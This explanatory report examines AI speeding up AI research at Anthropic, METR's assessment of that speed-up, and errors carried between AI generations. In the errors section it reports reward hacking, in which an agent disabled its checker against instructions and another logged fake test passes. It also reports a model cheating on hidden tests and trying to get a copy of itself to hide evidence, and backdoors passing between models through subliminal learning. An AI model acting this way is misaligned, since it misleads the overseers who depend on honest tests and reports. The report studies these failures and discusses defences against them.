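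Y = Cᵝ × N¹⁻ᵝ

Here Y is a researcher's output, C the amount of code, N the amount of other work, and β the share of time researchers spent on coding before AI. If C grows eightfold and N stays the same, Y grows by a factor of 8ᵝ. Kwa sets β at one half, which makes this factor √8, or about 2.8.

This model assumes that code can partly make up for a lack of other work, and Kwa then varies how easily it can do so. Let σ be the ease of substitution. At σ = 0, extra code is worthless without more of everything else, like a left shoe without a right one. If σ is high, code can largely replace other work. Let g be the speed-up in coding per hour, M the rise in total code and U the uplift. If researchers divide their time in the most productive way, then

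U = (βg^(σ−1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, each value of σ gives one possible combination of speed-up and uplift:

| Ease of substitution (σ) | Speed-up in coding per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers shift their time to that other work, so only an enormous coding speed-up could explain eight times as much code, and it would also free a lot of time for the other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend almost all their time on it, and a much smaller speed-up is enough. Kwa considers the first row implausible because it would leave Anthropic's researchers almost no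 time for coding.

The result is much more sensitive to β, the share of their time that researchers used to spend on coding. In the Cobb–Douglas model, an uplift of 2.8 at a share of 50% falls to 1.9 at 30% and rises to 4.3 at 70%. Kwa says he is quite uncertain about this share. He chose 50% because it is roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable.

He also considers the possibility that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. In one of his examples, AI makes low-stakes coding 22.6 times as fast but high-stakes coding only 2.8 times as fast, and the uplift is about 2.5. He takes 2.5 as his central estimate for the effect of coding agents alone. If AI also made other work 1.3 times as fast, the Cobb–Douglas figure would rise from 2.8 to about 3.2.

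The calculation assumes that a line of code written now is equivalent to one from before 2025, which there is good reason to doubt. In METR's first trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they used it. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough middle value. Dividing the eightfold rise in code by 1.83 gives a 4.4-fold rise, which lowers the uplift to about 2.

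Kwa replies that longer code can't explain most of the growth. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, and in his experience the newer models' code isn't much wordier. This is a reasonable argument about the recent growth, but it doesn't show that the extra code is valuable.

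Some of the code written with AI may be barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to chart how every task in a project depends on the others, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. They wouldn't have written such code by hand. Researchers may also write more code because AI has made it fun, whereas the model assumes that they put their time where it is most productive.

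Nate Rush, also at METR, thinks it plausible that a single researcher's uplift is 2, but objects to concluding so much from one measure. He suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and that about half of it might have very little value, which would leave roughly 2.5 times as much real code. In the Cobb–Douglas model, that would be an uplift of about 1.6. A commenter on Kwa's post raised a different problem. They said they could now test product ideas faster but found good ones about as often as before.

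The figures from Demirer and colleagues suggest a similarly modest uplift. In their study, 2.8 times as much coding activity went with 1.3 times as many releases. If research output at Anthropic responded to code in the same proportion, eight times as much code would give an uplift of about 1.7. The comparison is rough because it uses their highest figure for coding activity, and releasing software isn't the same as doing research. But it is based on observed output, unlike Kwa's value of β, which is a guess.

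An uplift of 2 or 3 would speed up AI development by a smaller factor, because experiments also need compute. Kwa cites AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that research speed might be roughly proportional to the speed of labour to the power of 0.55 times compute to the power of 0.45. With the same compute, an uplift of 2.83 would then make research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling its speed would take an uplift of about 3.5. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said AI's effect on its overall pace of progress was "well short of" a sustained doubling. That is compatible with Kwa's estimate for individual researchers, though Greenblatt's exponents are uncertain.

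## METR's outside assessment of research speed at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to assess whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, which counts of code and staff surveys don't show. In its assessment, published on 5 November, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on well-specified tasks, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the change. METR is highly uncertain about both conclusions.

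### What METR could examine

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the project, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). According to METR's summary, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic provided benchmark scores for internal models, data on the compute used in different areas of training, and historical data on the efficiency of its algorithms. It also shared headcounts, records of which staff had contributed to which advances, surveys, counts of code and its spending on agents. METR interviewed about 15 key employees on a wide range of topics, but not on particularly sensitive ones.

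Anthropic withheld a small number of items it considered too sensitive. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR also lacked unrestricted access to the company's internal systems and unreleased models, so it depended heavily on data that Anthropic had collected. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse the data.

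According to thezvi, the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and it had reasons for doubt. Improvements get harder to find as a field advances, and progress depends partly on growing compute, so a much faster pace would require remarkable growth in something else.

### How a capability index measures progress

A single benchmark can't track several years of progress, because early models score near zero on a hard benchmark and later models score near 100% on an easy one. A capability index combines many benchmarks by estimating each model's ability and each question's difficulty together.

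Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives a formula for a mathematics index, which Epoch AI scaled to be comparable with its general Capabilities Index (ECI). The probability that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. One extra unit of ability raises that to 73%, but going from four units above the difficulty to five raises it only from 98.2% to 99.3%. A program finds the values that best fit all the recorded answers. Models that took both old and new benchmarks connect the two, so the scale can continue after the old ones have become too easy.

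The scale's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 points and GPT-5 to 150, so GPT-5's higher score doesn't mean it is 15% more capable. Stretching the scale would multiply the growth rates before and after a change by the same number, leaving their ratio unchanged. But using that ratio to measure a change in the pace of progress assumes that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as one lower down.

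To estimate a change of pace, a researcher can fit a line with one bend:

y = s + gt + h × max(0, t − T)

Here y is the index score, s the starting score, t the time and T the date of the bend. Scores grow by g points a year before the bend and by g + h afterwards, so the acceleration is (g + h)/g. In a made-up example, a company's best model scores 100 in October 2023 and 130 in October 2025, a rise of 15 points a year. If its best model scores 160 a year later, growth has doubled to 30 points a year, an acceleration of 2. A single inaccurate score can change this result considerably, since a final score of 155 would give 1.7 and 165 would give 2.3.

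The real figures are similar. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader replotted METR's chart and put the recent trend at 29 points a year. METR's estimate of the acceleration implies that the earlier pace was about 15 points a year.

### The main result and how it varies

METR estimates that scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that, by this measure, Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

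The interval doesn't include every source of uncertainty. When METR varied the way it analysed the benchmarks, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR allows for this in its overall judgement and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The newest models also have a large influence on METR's estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7, and METR said its own figure is higher because it includes new unreleased models, according to Infobae.

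These models also help distinguish a lasting acceleration from a one-off jump. Suppose the company in the made-up example gains 15 points at once by training a much larger model, but otherwise keeps gaining 15 points a year. It also reaches 160 in October 2026, but a year later it has only 175, while a company that gains 30 points a year has 190. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, belonged to a new tier of larger models. thezvi thinks the public models alone could fit a jump at that point with no change of pace, but that the internal models rule this out.

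A mixture of the two is harder to exclude. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace also fits the data quite well. In that case, part of last year's gain won't recur, and the current acceleration is less than 1.9.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would make the comparison unfair to Anthropic. An acceleration of 1.4 would mean that in the past year Anthropic made about 17 months' worth of progress at its earlier pace, rather than 23.

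### Why METR rules out faster growth in compute

More compute usually produces a better model, and Anthropic's training runs have grown over time. But compute was already growing before October 2025 and contributing to the earlier pace, so it could have doubled the pace only by growing faster. METR examined Anthropic's data on training compute and is confident that faster compute growth did not cause the acceleration.

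The finding bears on an older explanation. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Forecasting AI Futures' analysis of Mythos Preview, suggested that Anthropic might have used an above-trend amount of compute, in which case progress could slow again once compute returned to trend. The analysis couldn't settle the matter because there were no reliable public estimates of the compute, whereas METR had internal data.

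If compute didn't speed up, better software had to supply all the extra growth. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment and saw only the public version. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms. Let c be the growth rate of compute and q the growth rate of efficiency, so that capability grows at q + c. If capability growth doubles while c stays the same, efficiency has to grow at

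2(q + c) − c = 2q + c

If compute and efficiency used to contribute equally, efficiency must now grow three times as fast as before. If compute contributed half as much as efficiency, the factor is 2.5. Cotra estimates a factor between 2.5 and 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

To convert this into a speed-up for researchers, Cotra assumes that their labour and the compute for their experiments matter equally. Researchers would then have to work four to nine times as fast. She raises this to perhaps ten times because faster progress uses up the easiest improvements sooner. That is close to the 12-fold uplift in the informal staff polls, but the similarity provides little further support for the estimate, because the polls are weak evidence and Cotra's calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling.

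### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. In the made-up example, growth rose from 15 to 30 points a year, so AI would be responsible for 12 of the extra 15 points. Without AI, the company would gain 18 points a year. Progress with AI would therefore be about 1.7 times as fast as without it (30/18), although the overall pace has doubled.

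Cotra writes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Some supporting evidence is public. METR found that staff interviews and surveys were consistent with a doubling caused by AI, and it ruled out the most obvious alternative, faster growth in compute. METR also thinks that AI's contribution has grown over time, and that other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

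The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposes a specific alternative explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company began to train reasoning models with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025, when they sped up by a similar factor. If each company had one such speedup, Anthropic's could be the same effect arriving later. Few people credited AI agents with OpenAI's speedup, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough to help much.

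Epoch AI's analysis makes this explanation more credible. It found that reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models, in addition to an initial jump. A change in training could therefore produce an acceleration as large as the one METR measured without much help from AI researchers.

METR was better placed than outsiders to test the idea, because it saw data on reinforcement learning and on compute in each area of training. It should have been able to see a sudden increase in compute for reinforcement learning. A better training method would be harder to separate from AI's contribution, especially if AI helped to develop it. The 80% figure is an informed judgement, and outsiders can't tell from the public evidence whether it is better supported than nostalgebraist's explanation.

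Even if METR is right, people still direct the research. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, rather than by contributing on its own. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress over the next twelve months, such as shortages of data or compute, and saw no evidence of significant ones. It isn't confident in this conclusion, because its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information.

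### Redactions and narrow tasks

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any information that wasn't already public. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

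Readers can check the reasoning about AECI but not the evidence that persuaded METR most, and METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Even people who saw the evidence found it hard to interpret, because much of it had several plausible explanations. METR's team disagreed about what it meant, though most of those who worked on the project settled on a doubling.

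Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, replied on the day METR published. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, though "it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his defence in full.

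This is a valid reason for secrecy, since a published list of successful methods would help competitors. It applies less to a growth rate that doesn't reveal the method behind it. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates of acceleration.

Another problem is that most of the benchmarks consist of tasks that a program can mark. Developers can use such tasks directly in reinforcement learning, so models may improve faster on them than on work that is hard to score. Epoch AI found acceleration in three measures that rely heavily on programming and mathematics, but not in a fourth, WeirdML V2, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It suggests that developers haven't trained models for such conditions.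 Epoch AI also had only about a year of earlier data for this test, so it could have missed a change.

Records of ordinary work might show how far the acceleration extends beyond benchmarks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that AI does much worse on real research tasks than benchmarks suggest. In OpenAI's data from June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's time horizons predicts. This is a good reason to doubt that a doubling on AECI means a doubling in useful research ability. But Naam had little data from Anthropic, which hadn't published the same detail, so the analysis doesn't test METR's result.

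METR also lists reasons why its estimate could be too low. Some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and AECI has sometimes understated the growth in AI's practical effects. Two weeks after the assessment, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded from METR's evaluations of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

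### Why Epoch AI's public index shows a steady pace

The top score on Epoch AI's public index has risen at a roughly constant rate since the change in 2024, which seems to contradict METR. The trends differ mainly because Epoch AI tracks the best score from any company, while METR tracks one company's models, including some that the public has never used.

A company that is behind the leader can speed up for some time without affecting the best score from any company. Suppose the leading company has a score of 150 and gains 15 points a year, while a rival at 140 starts to gain 30. The best score still rises by 15 points a year for eight months, until the rival catches up. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic was in the rival's position and has now caught up.

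The baselines differ too. METR's earlier period, March 2024 to October 2025, includes a time when OpenAI's progress had already sped up but Anthropic's hadn't. Measuring the whole industry over the same period therefore gives a higher starting growth rate and a smaller acceleration. This may partly explain why METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models.

| Measure | Models | Baseline | Result |
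|---|---|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | Anthropic's, including unreleased ones | Anthropic's pace before October 2025 | 1.9 times as fast |
| Epoch AI's public trend | Best from any company | Industry's pace before mid-to-late 2024 | About twice as fast, then steady |

Both results can be correct for now. But if Anthropic leads the industry, keeps up its new pace and releases its models, the public index should also begin to rise faster. If the public index doesn't, then probably either Anthropic was catching up or its own index exaggerates the acceleration. Forecasting AI Futures raised the possibility of exaggeration in its Mythos analysis, because Anthropic may optimise more heavily for the benchmarks it uses internally. But nostalgebraist observes that Anthropic's change of pace also appears in Epoch AI's version of the index.

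### Anthropic's threshold for a doubled pace

Since July 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how the company handles dangerous abilities, has defined a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic reaches the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. AI automation, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs, must also be a plausible cause.

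In its August public risk report, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi.

These statements conflict with METR's result less than they seem to, partly because comparing research speed with what it would be without AI is different from comparing it with the speed a year ago. In the made-up example, research was twice as fast as in the earlier period, but only about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. The timing also differs, because METR included models that Anthropic finished training after its August report.

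Definitions explain only part of the difference. METR also read the private version of the risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

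METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which accompanied the main assessment, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also judges that the public report understated the acceleration overall. In May, METR had criticised Anthropic's February report for neglecting the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

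Anthropic told investors in early November, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has. Her reading is reasonable, but it depends on the baseline. METR compares the current pace with an earlier average, while the policy requires twice the fastest sustained rate. If the company in the example had once sustained 20 points a year without much help from AI, its current 30 would be only 1.5 times as fast. METR warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The policy also refers to overall capabilities, whereas METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks.

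McCandlish said in his reply that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against the policy.

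## Errors made by AI systems when they build or train AI

An AI system can pass some of its mistakes on to the system it helps to build. An evaluator may accept a change that improves nothing. Defects may enter the new system's code or training data. A model may also acquire an unwanted trait from another model's output, even when that output looks harmless.

### False improvements

The Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own code and relies on tests to tell good edits from bad ones. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which helped to develop the system, reports that in one case the agent's language model wrote a log showing that all its unit tests (small checks of individual parts of a program) had passed, although it hadn't run any of them. The agent's logs become part of its input for later steps, so the agent then treated its edit as tested.

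*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) includes a log of this kind, which lists six passed tests, a running time of 0.001 seconds and an explanation of what each test had checked. The team found that the model tended to invent such results when its input was very long. The log is therefore a hallucination, like the birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 made up, and we needn't assume that the model was trying to deceive anyone.

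The team then asked the system to fix this fault. A hidden checking program scored each new agent from 0 to 2 on how well it avoided inventing results. Over 150 rounds, the best genuine solution scored 1.67. Another agent scored 2.0 after only two edits by stopping the checking program from detecting the fault instead of fixing it, despite an instruction to leave that part of the code alone. The researchers noticed this because the system keeps a record of every edit.

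Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the evaluator without doing the intended task. It is especially damaging in a self-improvement loop that favours high scorers. Here the false solution outscored the genuine one, so such a loop would tend to build its next versions from the false one. Zhang and colleagues warn that the loop could amplify unwanted behaviour over successive generations if the benchmark doesn't measure everything people care about. Hiding the checking code from the agents made hacking less frequent. The team found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents.

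Cheating can also distort an outside evaluator's measurements. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or breaks a task's rules. In some runs, the model had obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these runs:

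| Scoring of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Leaving the runs out doesn't solve the problem, because it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

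The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. Anthropic estimates that such horizons have recently doubled roughly every four months. At that rate, a 24-fold increase would take about 18 months, so a developer who counted the cheating as success could mistake it for that much progress.

METR had access to the model's unedited reasoning, and OpenAI told METR about incidents that internal monitoring had found. In some of these, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was reassured that the misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since training could have taught them to avoid detection. According to Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors*, OpenAI's agents also acted outside the limits of their tests in 2026, and the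 company delayed or paused some training in response.

### Training on model output

AI-written text makes up a growing part of the web, where developers collect training data. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported training a model on real data, then training each new model on the previous one's output for several generations. The models got progressively worse, an effect researchers call model collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes it mainly to a gradual loss of information about the real data.

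Rare facts are especially likely to be lost when each AI model is trained on documents written by the previous one. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 original documents, and each model writes 1,000 documents that mention the fact, on average, as often as its training data did. The chance that the first model's documents never mention the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, no later model can learn it. Over ten generations, the chance that the fact disappears rises to about 84%. It can't disappear if every training set also includes the original documents.

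Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested this remedy in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, using small language models of 9 to 125 million weights trained on simple children's stories. In each round, the latest model wrote a new collection of stories as large as the original. When the researchers replaced the old training data with the new stories, the models got steadily worse at predicting unseen text. By the eighth round, one was writing phrases such as "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When the researchers instead added the new stories to all the earlier data, the models' prediction error stayed level or fell.

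Adding stories also enlarges the training set, which might by itself explain the better result. To test this, the team ran a series in which AI-written stories still replaced the old data, but the training set grew by the same amount each round. The models still got worse, though more slowly.

For simple linear models, the difference follows from a formula. Let E be the squared error of the first model. If each round replaces the data, earlier researchers had shown that the error after n rounds is nE. If the data accumulate, it is

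E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds about 1.64E. In round n, the newest data make up only 1/n of the training set, so random errors in them shift the model only 1/n as far and add only 1/n² as much squared error. After ten rounds, the error is 10E with replacement and 1.55E with accumulation.

These results don't show that AI-written data are harmless. The language models were tiny, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so even the "real" data came from AI. When the team repeated the experiment with pictures of faces, accumulating data only slowed the decline, and later pictures lost details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated data can be worse than one trained on real data alone. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites researchers who found that collapse still occurs with mixed data,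 and others who argue that accumulation only delays it.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. In their theory, Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that grows without limit, so a model can avoid collapse by this definition and still be worse than it would have been with real data. Keeping the original data limits the damage. Regularly adding new real data is probably safer, and *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* cites evidence that this prevents collapse.

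Developers can also check AI-written data before using it. If a program can test whether a piece of code works or a mathematical answer is right, it can remove most of the wrong examples. Essays and advice are harder to check this way.

### Defects in AI-written code

Code per engineer at Anthropic has risen eightfold, so even if Claude's code is now about as good as human code, people or other programs have eight times as many defects to find.

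Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's automated reviewer raised issues in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines, averaging 7.5 issues per change, and in 31% of changes shorter than 50 lines, averaging 0.5. These averages work out to fewer than 7.5 issues per 1,000 lines in the large changes and more than 10 in the small ones. Large changes therefore don't seem to be written less carefully, but each one contains far more for a reviewer to find.

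Small changes can be dangerous. One single-line change looked routine but would have broken the login checks for a live service. The automated reviewer flagged it as critical, and the engineer later said they wouldn't have caught it.

Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect. That suggests few false alarms, though engineers may ignore doubtful comments without marking them. Anthropic also sells the reviewer. Its figures leave out defects the reviewer missed, and they don't separate AI-written code from human-written code, so they can't show which has more defects.

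Human review has not kept up. Before Anthropic introduced its automated reviewer, only 16% of proposed changes received substantial comments. According to figures quoted in *The 80% Threshold* (Vaughan, 2026), teams with heavy AI use merge 98% more changes, but review time rises by 91%. If review time means the work spent on each change, total review work almost quadruples (1.98 × 1.91 ≈ 3.8). If it means waiting time, each change takes nearly twice as long to get through review. Vaughan's figures are weak evidence of the size of the problem because the article is a personal blog post that reports them second-hand.

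Reviewers under such pressure may approve code without properly checking it. Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, told Cybernews that engineers can become "rubber stamps". He suggests measuring human oversight by how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it is.

Automated review can make up for some of this. Anthropic's reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai failures. Those bugs had all passed the company's existing checks, so catching a third of them is harder than catching a third of all bugs. But the other two-thirds would still have reached users, and a test on known failures can't show how well the reviewer would handle a new kind of fault.

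AI can also find defects that have already caused failures. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little other information. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the one responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates the work would normally take two or three days.

Automated review may help less when the same model writes and checks the code, because both copies can overlook the same errors. Similarly, in the Towers of Hanoi experiment, one model sometimes made the same mistake on repeated tries.

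### Traits that pass from one model to another

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" model through data that appear to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct the teacher to love cats, for example.
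2. They ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A program discards any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The researchers train the student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

The student model often names cats more frequently than before, although no training example mentioned them. One replied, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" This preference is harmless, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that other researchers have passed on backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers) in the same way. Removing every explicit reference to a trait from the data may therefore not keep it out of the next model.

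Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the teacher and student came from the same starting model, and not when they came from different ones. A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Let Δ be the small change in the weights that gives the teacher its trait, and let J be a matrix that describes how the model's number predictions respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's predictions then differ from the student's by JΔ. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

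Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η|JΔ|²

which is never negative. Learning to predict the teacher's numbers therefore tends to pull the student towards the teacher's weights, and some of that movement can carry the trait. In a student with a different starting point, the same weights do different jobs, so the calculation no longer applies.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) likewise argues that a shared starting point is necessary, because both models must connect the same trait with the same shifts in the numbers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) claims only that the effect is most consistent when both models share a starting point.

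Newer experiments support the weaker claim. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many student models on number lists and compared them with controls whose teachers had no added preference. When the teacher and student came from the same small Pythia model, 97% of students preferred the chosen animal more strongly than every control did, and their median increase in the probability of naming it was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both starting weights and training data order, only 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 points.

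In another training method, the student writes ordinary text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next token. The advantage of a shared start was much less clear with this method. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The method gives the student more direct information, because the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names even when the text mentions no animals. Leaving the names out of the training calculation sharply reduced the effect. Tang and colleagues consider the result particularly relevant because developers increasingly use this kind of training after pretraining.

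The effect is also fragile. Many of the experiments use LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the model's standing instructions. In one test, training raised the share of answers that named wolves from 9% to 50% when the instructions were the same as in training, but only to 13% when the researchers removed them. But Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights of a much smaller model, so LoRA isn't essential. Their strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary language.

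A new model pretrained from random weights doesn't have the same starting point as its predecessor. The strongest form of the effect is therefore more likely in later stages of training, when developers or AI agents train copies of one base model on each other's output. Tests of the finished model can reveal traits that testers thought to look for. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a way to identify acquired traits directly from changes in the student's weights, which might also reveal unexpected ones.

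### When defects accumulate

Whether errors build up from one generation of AI systems to the next depends on how many each generation adds and how many testing removes. Suppose each new system inherits the defects left in the last one and adds 100 of its own, and testing then removes 80% of the total. The first generation ends with 20 defects. The second has 120 before testing and 24 after. In later generations, the number left after testing levels off at 25.

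The number can keep growing if testing misses the inherited defects, or if old defects cause new ones. Let A be the number of defects each generation adds, r the share that testing removes and b the number of new defects that each inherited one causes. The number left after generation n is

Dₙ = (1 − r) × ((1 + b)Dₙ₋₁ + A)

If b is zero and r is above zero, the total approaches A(1 − r)/r over the generations. If b is above zero, defects grow without limit unless r exceeds b/(1 + b). For example, if every two inherited defects cause one new one, testing has to remove more than a third of all defects to prevent unlimited growth.

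| Testing removes | New defects per inherited defect | Left after generation 1 | Left after generation 2 | Later generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of all defects | 0 | 20 | 24 | level off at 25 |
| One third of all defects | 0 | 67 | 111 | level off at 200 |
| 80% of new defects, no inherited ones | 0 | 20 | 40 | rise by 20 each time |
| 20% of all defects | 0.5 | 80 | 176 | rise faster and faster |

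Traits that nobody tests for and inherited defects that testing misses can both persist. A faulty code edit accompanied by a falsified log can also persist unless somebody reruns the tests.

More code also requires better testing. If a generation adds 800 defects instead of 100, testing has to remove 97.5% of them, rather than 80%, to leave the same 20. The most damaging defects may be those that weaken the tests. If one of the 20 defects left in the first generation reduced the removal rate from 80% to 50%, the second generation would end with 60 defects instead of 24.

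## Models of the feedback loop and forecasts of self-building AI

I. J. Good, who proposed that machines could design better machines, also predicted where this would lead. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he argued roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
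3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The first step is a definition, so it isn't evidence that anyone will build such a machine. I. J. Good thought people probably would before the end of the twentieth century. The second step is true of design in the narrow sense, but making a new AI model also takes experiments, chips and electricity, and people still run the supply chains behind them. The third step is plausible. If people could design the first ultraintelligent machine, a better designer should be able to improve on it, unless the machine is already close to the best possible.

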